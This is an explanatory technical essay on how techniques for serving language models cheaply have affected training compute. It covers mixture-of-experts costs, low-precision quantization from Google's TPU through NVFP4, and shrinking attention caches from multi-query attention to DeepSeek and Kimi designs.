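The two Microsoft models are about equally good, so comparing them shows how this affects costs. The table uses the formula from the first section, in which a step takes as long as the reading or the arithmetic, whichever is longer. It assumes one H100 chip, one byte per parameter and even routing.

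| Tokens per step | Dense, 6.7 billion parameters | MoE, 52 billion parameters | Cheaper model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 ms | 0.4 ms | MoE, by a factor of 5 |
| 32 | 2.0 ms | 3.7 ms | Dense, by a factor of 1.8 |
| 300 | 2.0 ms | 14.1 ms | Dense, by a factor of 7 |
| 2,300 | 15.6 ms | 15.5 ms | About equal |
| 12,000 | 81 ms | 15.8 ms | MoE, by a factor of 5 |

MoE works well for a single user if there is enough memory to hold the model. With dozens or hundreds of users, the dense model is cheaper because the chip reads its few parameters once for everybody. MoE becomes cheaper again when each step processes thousands of tokens, because each expert then handles enough tokens to justify reading its parameters, and the saving in arithmetic lowers the cost.

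The table leaves out KV caches, and thousands of them wouldn't fit on one chip beside the model. Providers therefore spread the experts over many chips and pool the traffic. Each chip holds and reads only a few experts, and receives the tokens meant for them from all users. Tokens travel between chips in every MoE layer, so the connections have to be fast. NVIDIA's *Mixture of Experts Powers the Most Intelligent Frontier AI Models* explains that groups of more than eight H200 chips have to use a slower network, whereas NVIDIA's newer racks connect 72 chips directly. The company says these racks serve several large MoE models at a tenth of the H200's cost per token, though it is advertising its own product.

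Training doesn't have this problem because its batches are so large. GLaM trained on up to a million tokens at a time and sent each to 2 of 64 experts, so an average expert received about 31,000. MoE therefore suited training from the start, but it suits serving only when a provider has a great many users or can combine traffic from many customers. Customer demand removed the main obstacle to selling MoE models, though it didn't produce the design.

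### How much training compute it saves

Since the early papers compared models that often differed in several ways, they are a rough guide to what MoE itself contributes. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, made a more careful comparison at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. They trained more than 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters, tuning the settings for MoE and dense models separately. For each design, they estimated how much compute a dense model would need to reach the same loss:

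efficiency leverage = C_dense / C_MoE

This is the efficiency multiplier from the first section, so a leverage of 7 is worth a training budget seven times larger.

The share of experts in use mattered most. When the researchers held the arithmetic per token constant and added more experts, the loss kept falling, even at the lowest share they tried, 0.8%. Splitting experts into smaller ones helped up to a point and then did harm. Shared experts, the change that spread from Microsoft's work on serving, made only a minor difference, so they were probably not a large part of MoE's success.

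Leverage also grew with the training budget. Tian and colleagues predicted from runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP that a good design would cut compute by more than a factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP. They tested this by training an MoE model with 0.85 billion active parameters and a dense model with 6.1 billion on the same trillion tokens. The MoE model finished with a slightly lower loss and slightly better benchmark scores, using less than a seventh of the compute. It had 17.5 billion parameters in total, about three times as many as the dense model. Microsoft's version had cut compute by a factor of five but needed eight times the memory, so the compute savings seem to have grown while the extra memory shrank, although the two experiments used different data and sizes.

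A factor of 7 at 10²² FLOP doesn't guarantee the same at the frontier, where training runs are more than a thousand times larger. Suppose the loss of a dense model falls with compute as a · C^(−β), and that of an MoE model as b · C^(−β). The leverage is then (a/b)^(1/β), which is the same at every budget. Even a constant factor of 7 would be a big gain, but the leverage grows with compute only if the MoE model has a larger exponent β. The Ant Group results suggest that it does grow, as do those for GLaM, where dense and MoE models did about equally well on language-understanding tests at small sizes and MoE pulled ahead at larger ones. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) offers a theory of when extra experts mainly change the constant and leave the exponent unchanged.

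The Ant Group formulas also suggest that, for a given training budget, the best MoE model has fewer active parameters than the best dense model and trains on more text. At 10²² FLOP, by these formulas, an MoE model that uses about 8% of its experts would do 44% less arithmetic per token than the dense model and train on 1.8 times as much text. A lab that cared only about getting the best model for its training budget would therefore end up with one that also takes less arithmetic to serve.

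### Prices and the leading models

Buyers' prices fit this account fairly well. *The Price of Progress* compares open-weight models by their error rate on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, and by the cost of running them on it. In data up to November 2025, MoE models were most of the best deals at moderate and high cost, and their advantage seemed to grow as the error rate fell. Dense models were better value at the lowest accuracy, but stopped improving at an error rate of around 40%. The researchers suspect that experts must reach a minimum size to be useful, and that routing and communication overheads affect small models more.

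The study warns against attributing the gap to MoE. The MoE models in its sample are often newer, and may have had better data and better post-training. The dense models' plateau could partly reflect a lack of recent large dense models to compare. The study also uses the lowest price offered for each model, which probably comes from providers with a lot of traffic, where MoE does best, so its results don't show what the same models would cost a company that ran them for a few hundred employees.

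According to NVIDIA, the ten most intelligent open models on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard around the end of 2025 all used MoE, as did more than 60% of the open models released that year. The largest MoE models have also become sparser. GLaM used 8% of its parameters for each token, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses 3%. Kimi K3, which the Chinese lab Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* describes a router that picks 16 of 896 experts, compared with 8 of 384 in Kimi K2.5.

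This trend follows the scaling laws, and it makes serving harder. At half a byte per parameter, K3 needs about 1.4 TB of memory, so at least 18 H100s are needed just to hold it. An average expert processes one token in 56, compared with one in 32 in the example of 256 experts, so a provider needs a batch 1.75 times as large to keep each expert equally busy. LMSYS had to adapt its serving software because none of its existing MoE routines worked with K3 unmodified. A developer mainly concerned with serving a modest number of customers cheaply would probably not have chosen this design.

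Much less is known about closed models. NVIDIA writes that nearly all leading frontier models have used MoE since early 2025, but it gives no source, and it sells the hardware such models need. Google describes Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 2.5 as sparse mixtures of experts in its technical reports. OpenAI has built one too, the open-weight gpt-oss-120B, but that doesn't show whether its flagship models use the same design.

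## Did low-precision serving lead to low-precision training?

Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits, which makes decoding faster. Chips can also do arithmetic faster on shorter numbers, which helps training as well. NVIDIA has pretrained a 550-billion-parameter model mostly in 4-bit precision. Some of the ideas behind that came from work on cheaper serving, but other researchers had been lowering precision to speed up training since before companies sold access to language models.

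### What rounding does to a row of numbers

The simplest method stores each number as a small integer and keeps one scale for the whole group. With 8 bits, the number x_i becomes

q_i = round(127 · x_i / max|x|)

and multiplying q_i by max|x| / 127 recovers an approximation of it. With 4 bits, the integers run only from −7 to 7, so 7 replaces 127.

In the row 0.31, −1.20, 0.05, 0.74, the largest magnitude is 1.20, so 0.31 scales to 32.8, which rounds to 33 and converts back to 0.312. The table shows the recovered values for this row alone and then with a fifth number, 24, sharing its scale.

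| Original | 8 bits | 4 bits | 8 bits, with the 24 | 4 bits, with the 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0.312 | 0.343 | 0.378 | 0 |
| −1.20 | −1.200 | −1.200 | −1.134 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.047 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.74 | 0.737 | 0.686 | 0.756 | 0 |

If one number in a row is 20 times larger than the rest, storing the row at 8 bits per number leaves the others about as imprecise as 4 bits normally would, and storing it at 4 bits rounds the others to zero.

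Large language models produce outliers of this size. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) tried to cut the memory needed for inference and found that ordinary 8-bit methods failed as models grew. In models with about 6.7 billion parameters or more, outliers appeared in every layer, always in the same few positions of the list of numbers that represents a token. A 13-billion-parameter model had a perplexity of 12.45 at full precision but 19.08 with the simple formula above, which was worse than the 14.59 of a model half its size. Dettmers and colleagues kept the outlier positions in 16 bits and the other 99.9% of values in 8, which brought the perplexity back to 12.45 and still nearly halved the memory.

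This is post-training quantization, which converts a finished model. The alternative, quantization-aware training, lets the model adapt to the rounding:

1. The training program keeps every parameter in high precision.
2. Before using a parameter, it rounds it to the nearest 4-bit value and converts it straight back, which leaves the rounding error in place.
3. It computes the loss with the rounded parameters.
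4. In the backward pass it ignores the rounding. A rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so its true slope would stop all learning.
5. It applies the update to the high-precision copy.

In the 4-bit row above, 0.74 rounds to 0.686. An update of 0.01 raises the stored value to 0.75, which still rounds to 0.686. But the updates add up, and once the stored value passes 0.771, it rounds to 0.857.

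Quantization-aware training makes the finished model cheaper to run, but it doesn't make the training steps cheaper, because the arithmetic still happens in high precision and the rounding adds work. Low-precision training is a different technique, in which the chip does the training arithmetic on numbers with fewer bits.

### A chip for voice search

Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is the clearest early case of product pressure. Google had discussed special chips since 2006, but the few applications that could have used them ran practically free on spare capacity. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that this changed in 2013, when Google projected that speech recognition would force it to double its data centres if people used voice search for three minutes a day. Google's Hot Chips conference slides, *In-Data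 Center Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit*, put the need even higher, at two to three times the whole fleet if it used only ordinary processors. Google bought graphics chips (GPUs) for training, but set out to build its own chip that would make inference ten times more cost-effective than on GPUs. The chip was running in its data centres 15 months after the project started.

The TPU multiplies 8-bit integers, which can take a sixth of the energy and chip area of multiplying 16-bit floating-point numbers, so Google could fit 65,536 multipliers on a fairly small chip. On six of Google's own applications, the TPU was on average 15 to 30 times faster than an NVIDIA K80 GPU or an Intel server processor of the same period, and did 30 to 80 times as much arithmetic per watt. Low precision accounts for only part of this advantage. Strict limits on response time left the K80 underused,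 and Google ran it with its speed boost switched off. Slow memory access also limited the TPU on four of the six applications.

One of the six was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a human champion at Go. AlphaGo was the strongest Go program of its day, and it used a chip designed for voice search to evaluate many positions before each move.

Google built the next generation of TPUs, announced in 2017, for training as well as serving, and later trained GShard and the Gemini models on TPUs. The chip project and its large grid of multipliers carried over from serving to training, but the low precision did not. The training chips used a 16-bit floating-point format because training involves both very small and very large numbers, a range that 8-bit integers can't cover. Without voice search, Google would probably have kept buying GPUs for some time, as did its competitors, who also reached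 the frontier.

### Fewer bits for faster training

In *Deep Learning with Limited Numerical Precision* (2015), Gupta, Agrawal and colleagues at IBM started from training rather than serving, and wanted cheaper, faster hardware for it. They noted that most earlier studies of low precision had looked only at inference. Training is different because it makes many tiny changes to the parameters. If the smallest step a format can represent is 0.01, ordinary rounding turns an update of 0.002 into zero every time, and the parameter never moves. Gupta and colleagues used stochastic rounding, which turns 0.002 into 0.01 with a probability of 20% and into zero otherwise, so the average update is still 0.002. On a standard test of handwritten digits, one of their networks failed to train in 16 bits with ordinary rounding, but with stochastic rounding it reached an error of 0.83%, against 0.77% in 32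 bits.

Two years later a team at Baidu and NVIDIA made 16-bit training practical for much larger networks. Narang, Diamos and colleagues (2017), in *Mixed Precision Training*, open with the observation that bigger networks are usually more accurate but need more memory and computation to train. They did most of the work in 16-bit floating point and added two safeguards:

- A master copy of the parameters stays in 32 bits and receives the updates. In 16 bits, an update smaller than about 1/2048 of the parameter can vanish when the program adds it. A Mandarin speech model trained without the master copy lost 80% of its accuracy in relative terms.
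- The program multiplies the loss by a constant, such as 8, before the backward pass and divides it out again before the update, which lifts small gradients into the range that 16 bits can represent. One object-detection network failed to train without this step and slightly beat its 32-bit score with it.

Training memory roughly halved, and recent GPUs could do 16-bit arithmetic two to eight times as fast. Both groups had reason to lower precision even without wanting a cheaper product. The methods labs use now also derive directly from the 2017 recipe, since each later reduction in precision has kept its master copy of the weights.

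### DeepSeek's eight bits

DeepSeek trained V3 largely in 8-bit floating point, which in theory doubles the speed of the main computations compared with 16 bits. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), no large open-source model had done this before, although NVIDIA's software had supported it for some time. (Character.AI, a chatbot company, had described training its own models in 8-bit integers earlier in 2024.) *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) may explain the delay, since it argues that the 8-bit schemes then available weren't stable enough to save money. The fact that DeepSeek had to write its own low-level code also suggests this.

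Outliers were again the main problem, and DeepSeek dealt with them by making the groups smaller. Each run of 128 intermediate values has its own scale, as does each 128-by-128 block of parameters, so an outlier reduces precision only within its own group. A second problem was that the chips kept only about 14 bits when adding up products. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, this produced errors of nearly 2%. DeepSeek's code therefore moves the running total into 32-bit storage after every 128 products. The most sensitive parts, including attention and the router, stay in higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version's.

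That result passes the test of raising what a training budget can buy, but it is less clear whether serving contributed to it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* names three inspirations for its 8-bit training, and its reference list identifies one of them as LLM.int8(), a paper about inference. That citation may be a mistake, because the report describes the paper as an advance in low-precision training. Dettmers had also published a method in 2022 for storing data structures used in training in 8 bits, with a separate scale for each block of numbers, which is closer to what DeepSeek did. For the overall framework, DeepSeek credits the 2017 work by Narang and colleagues and a later study of 16-bit training.

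### NVIDIA's four bits

The path from serving to training is easier to trace at 4 bits. NVIDIA's NVFP4 format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. Every 16 numbers share an 8-bit scale, so each number takes 4.5 bits on average. NVIDIA introduced the format in a 2025 article about inference, then used it for training in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025).

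The training recipe reduces outliers with a Hadamard transform, which replaces a group of numbers with scaled sums and differences of them. A group of four such as 8, 0, 0, 0 becomes 4, 4, 4, 4, which is much easier to round. Transforming both sets of numbers before multiplying them leaves the result unchanged. NVIDIA's citations for this idea include QuaRot and QuIP#, two 2024 papers on quantizing models for inference, and training papers from 2025. The recipe also applies stochastic rounding to the gradients, a technique that Gupta and colleagues had used to train in 16 bits. When NVIDIA removed either technique partway through a run, the loss got worse. Research on serving therefore contributed one of the several techniques that made 4-bit training work.

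NVIDIA tested the recipe by training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens. The 4-bit version scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, against 62.62% for an 8-bit version. It scored about three points lower on coding, which NVIDIA suspects is noise. Training collapsed if every linear layer (the layers that do most of the multiplying) used 4 bits, so NVIDIA kept 16% of these layers at 16 bits.

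Those 16-bit exceptions reduce the speedup. NVIDIA's GB200 chips do 4-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 8-bit and four times as fast as 16-bit. If all linear layers take equally long at the same precision, the 4-bit run, with 16% of them in 16 bits, needs 0.16 + 0.84/4, or 37%, of the time that 16 bits would take. The 8-bit run, with about 5% of its layers in 16 bits, needs about 52%. The 4-bit run is therefore about 1.4 times as fast as the 8-bit run instead of twice as fast, and the parts of training that don't speed up at all reduce the gain further.

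The 4-bit model also finished with a loss about 1.5% higher. In a separate experiment, NVIDIA trained 8-billion-parameter models in NVFP4 and in an older 4-bit format. The older format's loss was about one percentage point further from the 16-bit result, and it needed 36% more training text to match NVFP4. At that rate, closing a 1.5% gap with extra text could use up everything saved by training in 4 bits instead of 8. NVIDIA's remedy takes less compute: it switches to higher precision for the last part of training, which removes much of the gap.

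NVIDIA has since used the method to pretrain a large model. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, pretrained in NVFP4 on 20 trillion tokens, which took about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At three points in the run, NVIDIA switched a copy of the model to 16 bits and trained it on another 74 billion tokens. The 4-bit run's loss was on average less than 0.4% higher than the copies' loss. But the copies had all already trained on trillions of tokens in 4 bits, so the comparison can't show what loss a model trained in 16 bits from the start would have reached. NVIDIA reports accuracy on a par with other leading open models, and mainly advertises how fast the model runs.

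Some work on 4-bit training has no connection with serving. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes training on chips that can't do 4-bit arithmetic. The method computes in 8 bits and uses 4 bits only to store intermediate values and send data between chips, because memory and communication limit the training of mixture-of-experts models.

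### Kimi K2 Thinking and faster rollouts

Quantization can also speed up the rollouts in reinforcement learning. The best-documented example is Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter open-weight model released in November 2025. Moonshot used quantization-aware training after pretraining to fit the experts' parameters to 4-bit integers. In its announcement, the company said it did this to reduce delays and memory use on inference servers, and reported that the model generates text roughly twice as fast. It also ran all its published benchmarks in 4 bits, so the 4-bit model was the flagship and no better 16-bit version was held back. The results included a score of 44.9% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, which Moonshot called a record.

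Liu Shaowei, an infrastructure engineer at Moonshot, described another benefit that month on the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu. A round of reinforcement learning often has to wait for a few very long rollouts, and faster decoding shortens the wait. Liu put the end-to-end gain at 10–20% per round of training. That makes the efficiency multiplier k about 1.1 to 1.2 for the reinforcement-learning part of the budget, which is useful but much smaller than the doubling in speed that customers get.

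An open-source team reproduced the method in January 2026. LMSYS's *Squeezing 1TB Model Rollout into a Single H200* explains that current H-series chips have no circuits for 4-bit integers, so they convert the parameters back to 16 bits before multiplying. For Qwen3-235B, 4-bit rollouts were only slightly faster than 8-bit ones. For Kimi K2 Thinking spread over two machines, there was hardly any difference.

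The big improvement came from fitting K2 on one machine with eight H200s. (The title suggests a single chip, but an H200 holds only 141 GB.) Together the eight chips hold 1,128 GB. K2's trillion parameters take about 1,000 GB at 8 bits, which leaves little room for KV caches, but only a little over 500 GB at 4 bits. Running on one machine avoids sending data between machines for every token, so rollouts take much less time.

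The LMSYS team also tested mismatches between training and rollouts by comparing the probabilities that the training program and the rollout software gave to the same tokens. With 4-bit rollouts and no rounding in training, the gap between these probabilities grew as training went on. With rounding in training and 16-bit rollouts, there was also a gap, because the model had learned to compensate for rounding errors that 16-bit rollouts didn't have. With 4-bit rollouts and rounding in training, the gap was about as small as with 16 bits throughout, and scores on AIME 2024 rose at about the same rate. However, simulating the rounding made the training steps noticeably slower, which cancelled part of the gain.

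DeepSeek has since done the same. It adopted quantization-aware training in 4-bit floating point to speed up deployment, and *DeepSeek-V4* describes using the 4-bit parameters for reinforcement-learning rollouts too. At both companies, the serving benefit seems to have come first, with faster training as an added benefit. A lab without customers would have had a weaker reason to do this.

### How many bits are left to remove?

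Moonshot chose quantization-aware training because it found that ordinary quantization often substantially reduced performance on the very long answers that reasoning models write, where small errors can build up. Answer length alone doesn't predict how much performance drops. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares NVIDIA's released 4-bit model with the 16-bit version on 13 measures, five of which appear here in order of answer length.

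| Test | Tokens per attempt, 16-bit | 16-bit score | 4-bit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tau2 Telecom (customer service) | 7,076 | 59.65 | 60.96 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 15,552 | 76.45 | 75.38 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 24,569 | 52.20 | 52.20 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 76,219 | 24.44 | 22.05 |
| BrowseComp (web search) | 142,589 | 39.50 | 39.50 |

The largest loss is on Terminal-Bench, but the test with the longest attempts shows no loss. Scores fall by an average of about 0.15 points across all 13 measures, so a well-made 4-bit model loses very little performance overall, though it may lose more on particular tasks.

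Another limit concerns how long a model has trained. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues fitted scaling laws to more than 465 training runs in *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024). They found that the loss added by post-training quantization follows

added loss = C · (D^a / N^b) · e^(−P/c)

where D is the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters, P the number of bits, and the other letters are fitted constants. More parameters make a model easier to quantize and more training text makes it harder. At low enough precision, further pretraining eventually makes the quantized model worse. This puts two ways of saving money at odds, since companies also cut serving costs by training small models on far more text than would be best for the training budget alone.

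Their largest models had only 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on only 26 billion tokens. Later work also disputes the cause of the damage. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping, 2025) studied open models trained on up to 15 trillion tokens. It found that the damage grows mainly when the learning rate (the size of the updates) falls towards the end of training, largely regardless of how much text came before. If this is right, labs can reduce the problem by changing the training schedule.

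Kumar and colleagues also estimated that the best precision for training is about 7 or 8 bits. Below that, a lab would need so many more parameters to make up for the lost precision that it would do better to train at higher precision. NVIDIA's results suggest that the best precision depends on the method, because scaling values in small groups, transforms and stochastic rounding all reduce the damage that plain rounding to 4 bits would do.

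Even so, labs are running out of bits to cut. Going from 32 bits to 4 cut the size of a stored number by a factor of 8 in about a decade. Including the shared scales, NVFP4 takes 4.5 bits per number, and a 1-bit format with the same scales would take 1.5, so labs could cut the size by at most another factor of 3.

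## Did smaller attention caches make long reasoning possible?

Storing the KV cache in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks it by a factor of four. Changes to attention have shrunk it by factors of eight to nearly a hundred. The engineers who began this work wanted faster answers, and their early designs barely helped training. Smaller caches started to matter more at the frontier when models began to write tens of thousands of tokens before answering.

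### What the cache holds

Attention lets a model use earlier tokens when it processes a new one. In each layer, the model turns every token into three lists of numbers, called its query, key and value. It then handles a new token as follows:

1. It multiplies the token's query, q, by the key k_j of each token so far, which gives each of them a score.
2. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
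3. It adds up the values v_j in proportion to those weights.

Leaving out a scaling constant, the formula is

output = Σ_j w_j · v_j, where w_j = exp(q · k_j) / Σ_i exp(q · k_i)

If three tokens score 3, 1 and 0, their weights are 84%, 11% and 4%, so the output consists mostly of the first token's value. Each layer makes many such comparisons in parallel, called heads, with different queries, keys and values.

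The model uses each query only once, but it needs the keys and values again for every later token, so it keeps them in the KV cache. Each token adds this many bytes:

2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

For each token, the attention cache stores a key and a value in every head of every layer. A model with 80 layers and 64 heads of dimension 128, at 2 bytes per number, needs about 2.6 MB of cache per token. One user's context of 131,072 tokens then takes 344 GB, more than four H100s can hold.

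### Sharing keys and values between heads

Noam Shazeer proposed the first large cut to the cache, multi-query attention, in *Fast Transformer Decoding* (2019). Each head has its own queries, but all the heads in a layer share one set of keys and values. In the example, this cuts the cache by a factor of 64, to 5.4 GB.

The paper's stated purpose was faster decoding, since training was already fast. To generate each token, the model has to load all the stored keys and values again. The number of memory accesses per arithmetic operation is roughly

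- n/d + 1/b with ordinary multi-head attention
- n/(d·h) + 1/d + 1/b with multi-query attention

where n is the number of tokens, d the length of the list that represents each token, h the number of heads and b the number of users in the batch. For 8,192 tokens, a list of the same length, 64 heads and 128 users, the ratio falls from about 1 to about 0.02. A larger batch can't achieve this with ordinary attention, because it only reduces 1/b.

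Shazeer tested the idea on small translation and language models, widening other layers to keep the total number of parameters the same. Decoding time fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds per token, while training time hardly changed, from 13.2 to 13.0. On the language model, perplexity rose slightly, from 29.9 to 30.2. Shrinking the cache by the same amount with fewer or smaller heads raised it more, to between 30.9 and 31.2.

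Multi-query attention began purely as a serving technique, although no mass market for language models existed in 2019. Within three years, Google used it in a flagship model, PaLM. But it reduced model quality and sometimes made training unstable. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) reports that several multi-query models trained from scratch at Google had frequent loss spikes, and that training failed immediately when those models were fine-tuned on tasks with long inputs.

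Their alternative, grouped-query attention, divides the heads into groups, each with its own keys and values. If the 64 heads in the example form groups of eight, the cache is 43 GB. Ainslie and colleagues also showed how to convert a finished model by averaging the keys and values within each group, then training the model further with 5% of the original pretraining compute. They measured the results on two sizes of T5, an older Google model.

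| Model | Time per sample | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Large, multi-head | 0.37 s | 46.0 |
| XXL, multi-head | 1.51 s | 47.2 |
| XXL, multi-query | 0.24 s | 46.6 |
| XXL, grouped-query (8 groups) | 0.28 s | 47.1 |

Converting the XXL model from multi-head attention made it over five times faster, with a small loss of quality. The converted model was still both better and faster than the smaller multi-head model, so a company with a fixed budget per answer could use the saving to serve a stronger model. The scores come mostly from summarisation, which Ainslie and colleagues admit is hard to grade, so the small differences between the XXL versions may not mean much.

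### Character.AI

Shazeer left Google with Daniel De Freitas and founded Character.AI, which gave him a product to use his idea on. The company's chatbots played characters, most of them written by users. ZenML's *Scaling a High-Traffic LLM Chat Application to 30,000 Messages Per Second* summarises a talk by a Character.AI engineer, who said traffic grew from about 300 messages a second to over 30,000 in 18 months. In a June 2024 technical post, reproduced in Park's *Character.AI* (2024), the company said it handled more than 20,000 queries a second, about a fifth of Google Search's traffic.

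The post calls the size of the KV cache the key bottleneck in serving. Character.AI trained its own models, so it could change their design, and it cut the cache more than 20-fold in three ways:

- Every layer used multi-query attention. The company put this saving at a factor of 8 compared with the grouped-query attention in most open models, while the engineer spoke of a factor of 5.
- Only one layer in six attended to the whole conversation. The others covered just the last 1,024 tokens.
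- Neighbouring layers shared a cache, which saved another factor of 2 to 3.

The short windows save more in longer conversations, shrinking the cache by a factor of about 1.7 at 2,000 tokens and about 3.7 at 8,000. Multiplying these factors by the company's other figures gives a total reduction of more than 20-fold, even at 2,000 tokens.

Small caches were also practical to keep between messages. The average message on Character.AI came after 180 earlier ones, and reprocessing them every time would have been far too expensive. The company stored the caches in the servers' ordinary memory, thousands of conversations to a server, and sent each user back to the same machine. This let it reuse about 95% of the work. The engineer said the company would go bankrupt without this.

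Character.AI says its serving costs fell by a factor of 33 from late 2022 to June 2024. That figure reflects all of its changes, including the use of 8-bit integers for parameters, intermediate values and caches. The company also trained its models in 8 bits so that they would behave the same way in use as in training. *Character.AI's Kaiju* (Ellis, 2025) reports, citing a later company post, that 8-bit training was up to 30% faster.

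The effect on quality is less clear. The 2024 post reports no loss, including on a test of finding one fact in a long text. An outside team, Rajput, Sheng and colleagues (2024), combined short windows with shared caches in *Inference-Friendly Models With MixAttention*. They saved a lot of memory without losing performance on short or long tasks, though only some arrangements of the layers maintained quality on every measure. But Character.AI's later post, which describes models of 13 to 110 billion parameters, says multi-query attention can hurt some benchmarks of general ability. The company considered this tradeoff worthwhile for its own purposes. According to ZenML, it had adopted the method after finding that user engagement didn't suffer much, a less demanding standard than a frontier lab would set.

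The engineer also said that when the company started a big training run, which could last three months, it made users wait longer so that researchers could use some of the chips. Any saving in serving therefore freed chips for training. This is the limited benefit described in the first section, where a lab moves money from one budget to the other, and it didn't take Character.AI to the frontier. In 2024 Google licensed Character.AI's technology, and Shazeer and De Freitas returned to Google with about 30 colleagues. According to The Batch's *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*, Character.AI then planned to build on other developers' open models.

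Google's Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models released in March 2025, has the same pattern as Character.AI's models, with one global layer in six and windows of 1,024 tokens in the rest. This similarity doesn't show that Google took the design from Character.AI, because short windows were well known by then. Shazeer had tested them in 2019 alongside multi-query attention.

### Compressing the keys and values

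Both ways of sharing keys and values lose some quality, as *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) notes. DeepSeek looked for a smaller cache without that loss and introduced multi-head latent attention in DeepSeek-V2 in 2024. It works in three steps:

1. For each token, the layer computes one short list of numbers, the latent vector, and stores it in the cache.
2. When a later token needs the keys and values, the layer reconstructs them for every head from the latent vector, using learned tables.
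3. A small extra key, also in the cache, carries the token's position.

The heads can then have different keys and values while the cache holds only one compressed record. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* puts V3's cache at 70 KB per token, compared with 327 KB for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 KB for Meta's Llama-3.1 405B, which both use grouped queries. V3's cache is still larger than a multi-query cache, because each layer stores as many numbers as 2.25 ordinary key-value heads.

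DeepSeek's own *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes the method's performance as comparable to that of ordinary multi-head attention. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) says it performs better. If even the weaker claim is right, DeepSeek removed the trade-off that had worried Ainslie and colleagues. The method was still meant to improve inference. Training benefited only a little, from the memory saved by also compressing the queries.

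### Reading only part of the cache

A latent cache still grows with every token, and the model has to compare each new token with all of it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* addresses this with sparse attention. A small, fast component called the lightning indexer gives each earlier token a rough score, and the main attention step uses only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. In a context of 131,072 tokens, it skips about 98%. With a cache of V3's size, it reads about 0.14 GB per token, plus whatever the indexer needs, instead of 9.2 GB.

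DeepSeek added the indexer to a finished model, V3.1-Terminus. It first trained only the indexer, on 2.1 billion tokens, to imitate the model's attention weights. It then trained the whole model with sparse attention on another 944 billion tokens. The new version did about as well as the old one on standard benchmarks and in human preference ratings, and it scored four points higher on an independent test of reasoning over long documents.

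Sparse attention saves arithmetic and memory traffic but doesn't by itself shrink the cache, because a later token may need any entry. The indexer also has to score every earlier token. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) points out that on long enough inputs the indexer takes more computation than the attention it is supposed to save.

DeepSeek's later models combine several of these ideas. *DeepSeek-V4* merges the cache entries of several neighbouring tokens into one before the indexer selects among them, which shortens both the cache and the list to score. All heads share each merged entry, as in Shazeer's design, and use it as both key and value. With these changes, V4 handles a million tokens of context. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) also shares the main cache between layers, as Character.AI did, and stores it in 4 bits. Most prompt tokens can skip much of the computation in the second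 half of the network, so the model uses 8 billion parameters per prompt token and 16 billion per generated token.

### Kimi K3 and a cache that doesn't grow

Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size table, called the state, which the model updates at every token. The millionth token therefore takes no more compute than the thousandth, but the table can't hold everything, so earlier versions generally did worse than full attention.

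Moonshot's version, Kimi Delta Attention, writes corrections into the state instead of just adding new values. Suppose the state returns 3 for some key, and a new token pairs that key with the value 5. With an update strength of 0.5, the layer adds half the difference, so the state now returns 4. Learned gates also make parts of the state fade at different speeds, which leaves room for new information.

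Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, combined such layers with some latent-attention layers in a model with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. They compared it with an identically trained model that used latent attention throughout. The mixed model needed up to 75% less cache and decoded up to six times faster at a million tokens. It also scored higher on every task they tested, which is unusual for a more efficient form of attention, and kept its advantage in reinforcement learning. These are the developers' own tests of a fairly small model, but the comparison is cleaner than most in this field.

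Moonshot then used the design in Kimi K3, a much larger model. Of its 93 layers, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention and 24 use latent attention. With the model spread over eight chips, LMSYS puts the state for the Kimi Delta Attention layers at about 54 MB per request on each chip, regardless of text length, and the cache for the latent attention layers at about 27 KB per token. At a million tokens, that cache takes 27 GB. It would take about 105 GB if all 93 layers used latent attention, and the model in the first example would need 2.6 TB.

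K3 also adds a component called Attention Residuals, which lets each layer draw selectively on the outputs of earlier layers, whereas an ordinary transformer adds them all up. Its experts now work on a compressed version of each token, which makes them cheaper to run. According to *Kimi K3* (2026), the model uses 104 billion parameters per token, and all the changes together, including better data and training, make it about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as Kimi K2. The share of that gain due to attention is unknown. K3 beat every other open model in Moonshot's tests but trailed the best closed models of July 2026.

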